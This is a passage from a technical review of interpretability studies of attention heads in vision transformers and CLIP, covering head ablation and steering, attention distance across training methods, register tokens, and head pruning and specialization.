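Gandelsman and colleagues tested the names they had given to heads on Waterbirds, a set of pictures that combine water birds and land birds with water and land backgrounds. Models tend to judge the bird by its background. When they replaced the direct contributions of heads named for places with averages, the Large model's accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. The best of five random sets of ten heads also raised accuracy, to 57.7%, so part of the gain was not specific to the heads named for places. In the Huge model, the gain was only 6 points.

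CLIP may classify a melon as a pot if the picture contains the word "pot". According to *Dyslexify* (2025), attention layers add information about the word to the class token, and a probe can suddenly read the word there in the second half of the network. The proposed defense removes only what a selected set of heads writes to the class token. The heads can still affect the patches as usual, so this is a good way to test a head's contribution to a label.

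Even these heads differ from one another. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) shows one head that accurately located the word "pot" on a melon but covered only part of "cauliflower" on a boar, and another that did well on "cauliflower" but missed "pot". For two heads, the attention maps also highlighted distracting areas, while maps of each patch's effect on the output highlighted the text. These are individual examples, but they show why an attention map is a poor basis for naming a head.

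At the class token, the head attended to the cat's ears and face. Replacing what it had collected there was enough to change the model's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie", which is direct causal evidence that the head can affect the label. But the test covered only one pair of labels in one model, and an answer is easier to switch when the two labels already have similar scores. Calling it a "cat head" would require testing it on other animals and on things that aren't animals.

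Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, combined naming and intervention more systematically. They studied heads in the language model of LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-language model, so their results concern how the language model uses image tokens, not how the image encoder produces them. For a property such as color, they ranked the heads by the share of each head's output that the directions of color words could explain.

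They then reversed the sign of the highest-ranked heads' outputs. With 16 heads reversed, color words almost disappeared from the model's captions, and caption quality stayed above 80% of its original score. In one example, the caption changed from a dachshund in "a pink sweater" to a dachshund in "a sweater". Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five raised the number of words for the chosen property by more than 60%. Random heads from the same layers served as a control.

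The evidence is most convincing for numbers. The heads ranked highest for two datasets of digits overlapped considerably, and reversing them also reduced accuracy on traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. Because the traffic-sign task played no part in naming these heads, this effect makes the name much more credible.

Reversing a head's sign, however, removes the head's contribution and adds an equally strong one in the opposite direction. The experiments therefore show that these heads can control what the model writes, but they probably overstate how much it normally relies on them. Some heads even reduce performance in normal use. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports that removing a single head from CLIP can raise average recall in image retrieval by up to 1.2%.

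Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* that heads are minimally specialized. They measured how unevenly the 12 heads in each layer contributed to a vision transformer's top answer. The contributions were only slightly more concentrated than when the researchers divided the same dimensions into 12 random groups.

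This is evidence against the idea that a few heads recognize each class, but weaker evidence against the idea that some heads handle color or shape. If one head always supplied color, another always supplied shape, and every image needed both, their contributions would look evenly spread even though each head had its own role.

### How far heads attend under different training

Researchers often summarize a head by its average attention distance,

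$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert p_i - p_j\rVert$$

where $p_i$ is the place of patch $i$ in the image and $N$ is the number of patches. If the image is one unit wide and high, a head that attends equally to every patch has a distance of about 0.52. A large distance therefore doesn't distinguish a head that finds matching patches far away from one that averages the whole image.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the original vision transformer that attended to most of the image even in the lowest layers. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that the low layers of supervised models mix local and global heads, while the highest layers have only global ones.

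Walmer and colleagues found that this depends on training. All six of their models had many global heads in the first layers and shorter distances around layers 3 to 6, so none of them simply moved from local to global. After that they diverged:

| Training | Heads in the last layers | Class token's average attention map |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, CLIP | All global | Sparse, repeating patterns |
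| DINO, MoCo | All global | A blob near the center |
| MAE, BEiT | Local and global | Varied |

The blobs in DINO and MoCo probably reflect where photographers place the main object. MAE and BEiT have to reconstruct every part of an image, which may be why their heads keep a wider range of distances.

The patterns in supervised models and CLIP are harder to explain because they have no apparent spatial meaning. They recur across heads and layers, and they appear for patches as well as for the class token. Since they remain after averaging over 5,000 photographs, they must depend largely on position in the grid rather than on each photograph's content. When they appear, around the middle of the network, the class token's attention overlaps less with the main object, but the models' features keep improving. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the scene analysis is complete by this point and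 that these layers compute the final answer. If so, the late heads collect evidence for a label from places that don't show the object.

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared contrastive training, which MoCo uses, with masked training. Contrastive models had longer-range attention, but in later layers this attention became nearly the same for every head and every query patch. If a dog patch and a lawn patch both attend to the dog, the head is giving every patch the same summary rather than grouping each patch with others of its kind. Masked models attended more locally and relied more on texture.

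*A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) proves a version of this contrast for simplified data. Under contrastive training, patterns shared across the whole image produce larger gradients, so the model learns them first, and they are enough to minimize the loss. Masked reconstruction requires the model to learn local patterns as well. The strong object binding in DINOv2 need not conflict with this result, because DINOv2 also trains on individual patches, and the binding probes were applied to the residual stream rather than the attention maps.

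Attention distance also doesn't show whether a model needs the distant information. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests this with pairs of pictures that contain the same pieces in different arrangements, so a model can recognize both objects only from their overall shape. The researchers restricted attention in different layers to patches at most one or two steps away. This hurt recognition most in the middle layers and less in the early and late ones. Restricting attention to distant patches did little harm. Global heads in the last layers may matter less for recognizing shapes than their long range suggests.

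### Background patches and registers

A head can also attend to a patch because the model has stored something there. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarizes the original evidence from Darcet and colleagues, who found that a small number of patch vectors in the largest DINOv2 model become unusually long. These vectors tend to come from patches of uniform background, which add little to what their neighbors already show. Probes recover less about the patch's own pixels from these vectors than from ordinary ones, but more about the image as a whole. The model seems to overwrite redundant patches and use them as working space.

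*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that fewer than ten neurons are consistently active in these patches, and that the patches' vectors grow after the feed-forward networks, not after attention. Heads begin to concentrate on these patches in the following layers. The class token is among the tokens that attend to them strongly, so a map that shows it attending to the sky may mean it is collecting a summary of the whole scene.

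This attention is content-driven in a sense, because the locations of the storage patches depend on the image's content. It is not semantic grouping, since the patches don't have to resemble the query or belong to the same object. Lepori and colleagues saw similar attention from objects to empty background in their same-different tasks, and suspected the same cause.

Register tokens give the model separate space for this purpose. Siméoni and colleagues found that when they scaled DINOv3 to 7 billion parameters, the storage patches came back, mostly in sky and other plain areas. Adding four registers removed them, while a change to the attention mechanism left some in place.

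The "router" heads that Książek and colleagues describe in DINOv2 may be part of the same mechanism. The isolated patches that they single out are often outside the main object. The researchers trained probes to classify an image from just one of its final tokens:

| Token | DINOv2, Small | DINOv2, Base |
|---|---|---|
| Class token | 71.1% | 78.0% |
| Patch with the longest vector | 43.8% | 71.7% |
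| Patch singled out by a router head | 37.7% | 54.8% |
| Ordinary patch in the same head's map | 41.2% | 47.7% |

In the Base model, the longest vector contains almost as much information about the label as the class token does, and the router's patch contains somewhat more than an ordinary patch. In the Small model, the router's patch contains less than an ordinary one, so storage can't be the whole explanation. Router heads also occur in versions of DINOv2 with registers, and most are in the first two layers. Router heads may have some other function that nobody has identified.

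### Pruning and specialization studies from 2026

If a few heads collect most of the useful information, a model should be able to work without the rest. Książek and colleagues tested this by learning which of DINOv2-Base's 144 heads to keep. The model reached 82.1% accuracy on ImageNet with 48 heads and 75.4% with six. The choice of heads matters, since six random heads gave 62.5%.

However, the researchers retrained the rest of the network after removing heads, which allowed the feed-forward layers to compensate. The result therefore shows how few heads are enough for classification after retraining, but the original model may use more. The heads kept most often included smooth local heads, routers, and heads that pick out objects or parts. Keeping only heads that group by content was apparently not the best choice when few could remain.

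In one model with 12 heads left, removing a single head lowered accuracy by 53.6 points, and removing another lowered it by 31.3. The researchers present this as evidence that router heads are important, although neither head is among the four they name as the most consistent routers in the deeper layers. Any head is also likely to matter more when only 11 others remain.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, measured a simpler kind of specialization, between objects and background. For each head, they added up the attention that every patch received. They then calculated the probability $A_h$ that a random object patch received more than a random background patch, and scored the head as

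$$\max(A_h,\ 1 - A_h)$$

A score of 0.5 means no preference, and 1 means a complete separation in either direction. The average score was 0.606 in an encoder where every patch could attend to every other, and 0.577 in a matched encoder where most layers limited attention to small windows. Among 16 public image encoders, all 11 with full attention scored higher than the five with windowed attention.

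These averages are not far above 0.5, and part of that margin may be an artifact of the scoring. The score takes the stronger direction separately for each image, so a head that favored objects in half the images and background in the other half would still look specialized. In the researchers' maps, many heads do seem to keep the same preference across images. But a head that always attended to the center would also score well, because objects are usually there.

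Across several versions of their encoder, higher scores correlated with better results on 22 benchmarks ($r = 0.86$), though the researchers do not interpret this as causal. They also gave each head an outlet that absorbs attention without adding content. In versions with sliding windows, 94–97% of heads sent a larger share of their background attention than of their object attention to this outlet. Much of ordinary heads' attention to the background may therefore exist only because the softmax forces the weights to sum to one.

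Training can make heads that specialize by content also specialize by position. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026), the heads of a standard DINOv2 model pick out different features within an image, but on average across ImageNet, most of them concentrate on the center. Training with two additional loss terms made the heads favor different regions while still responding to different content.
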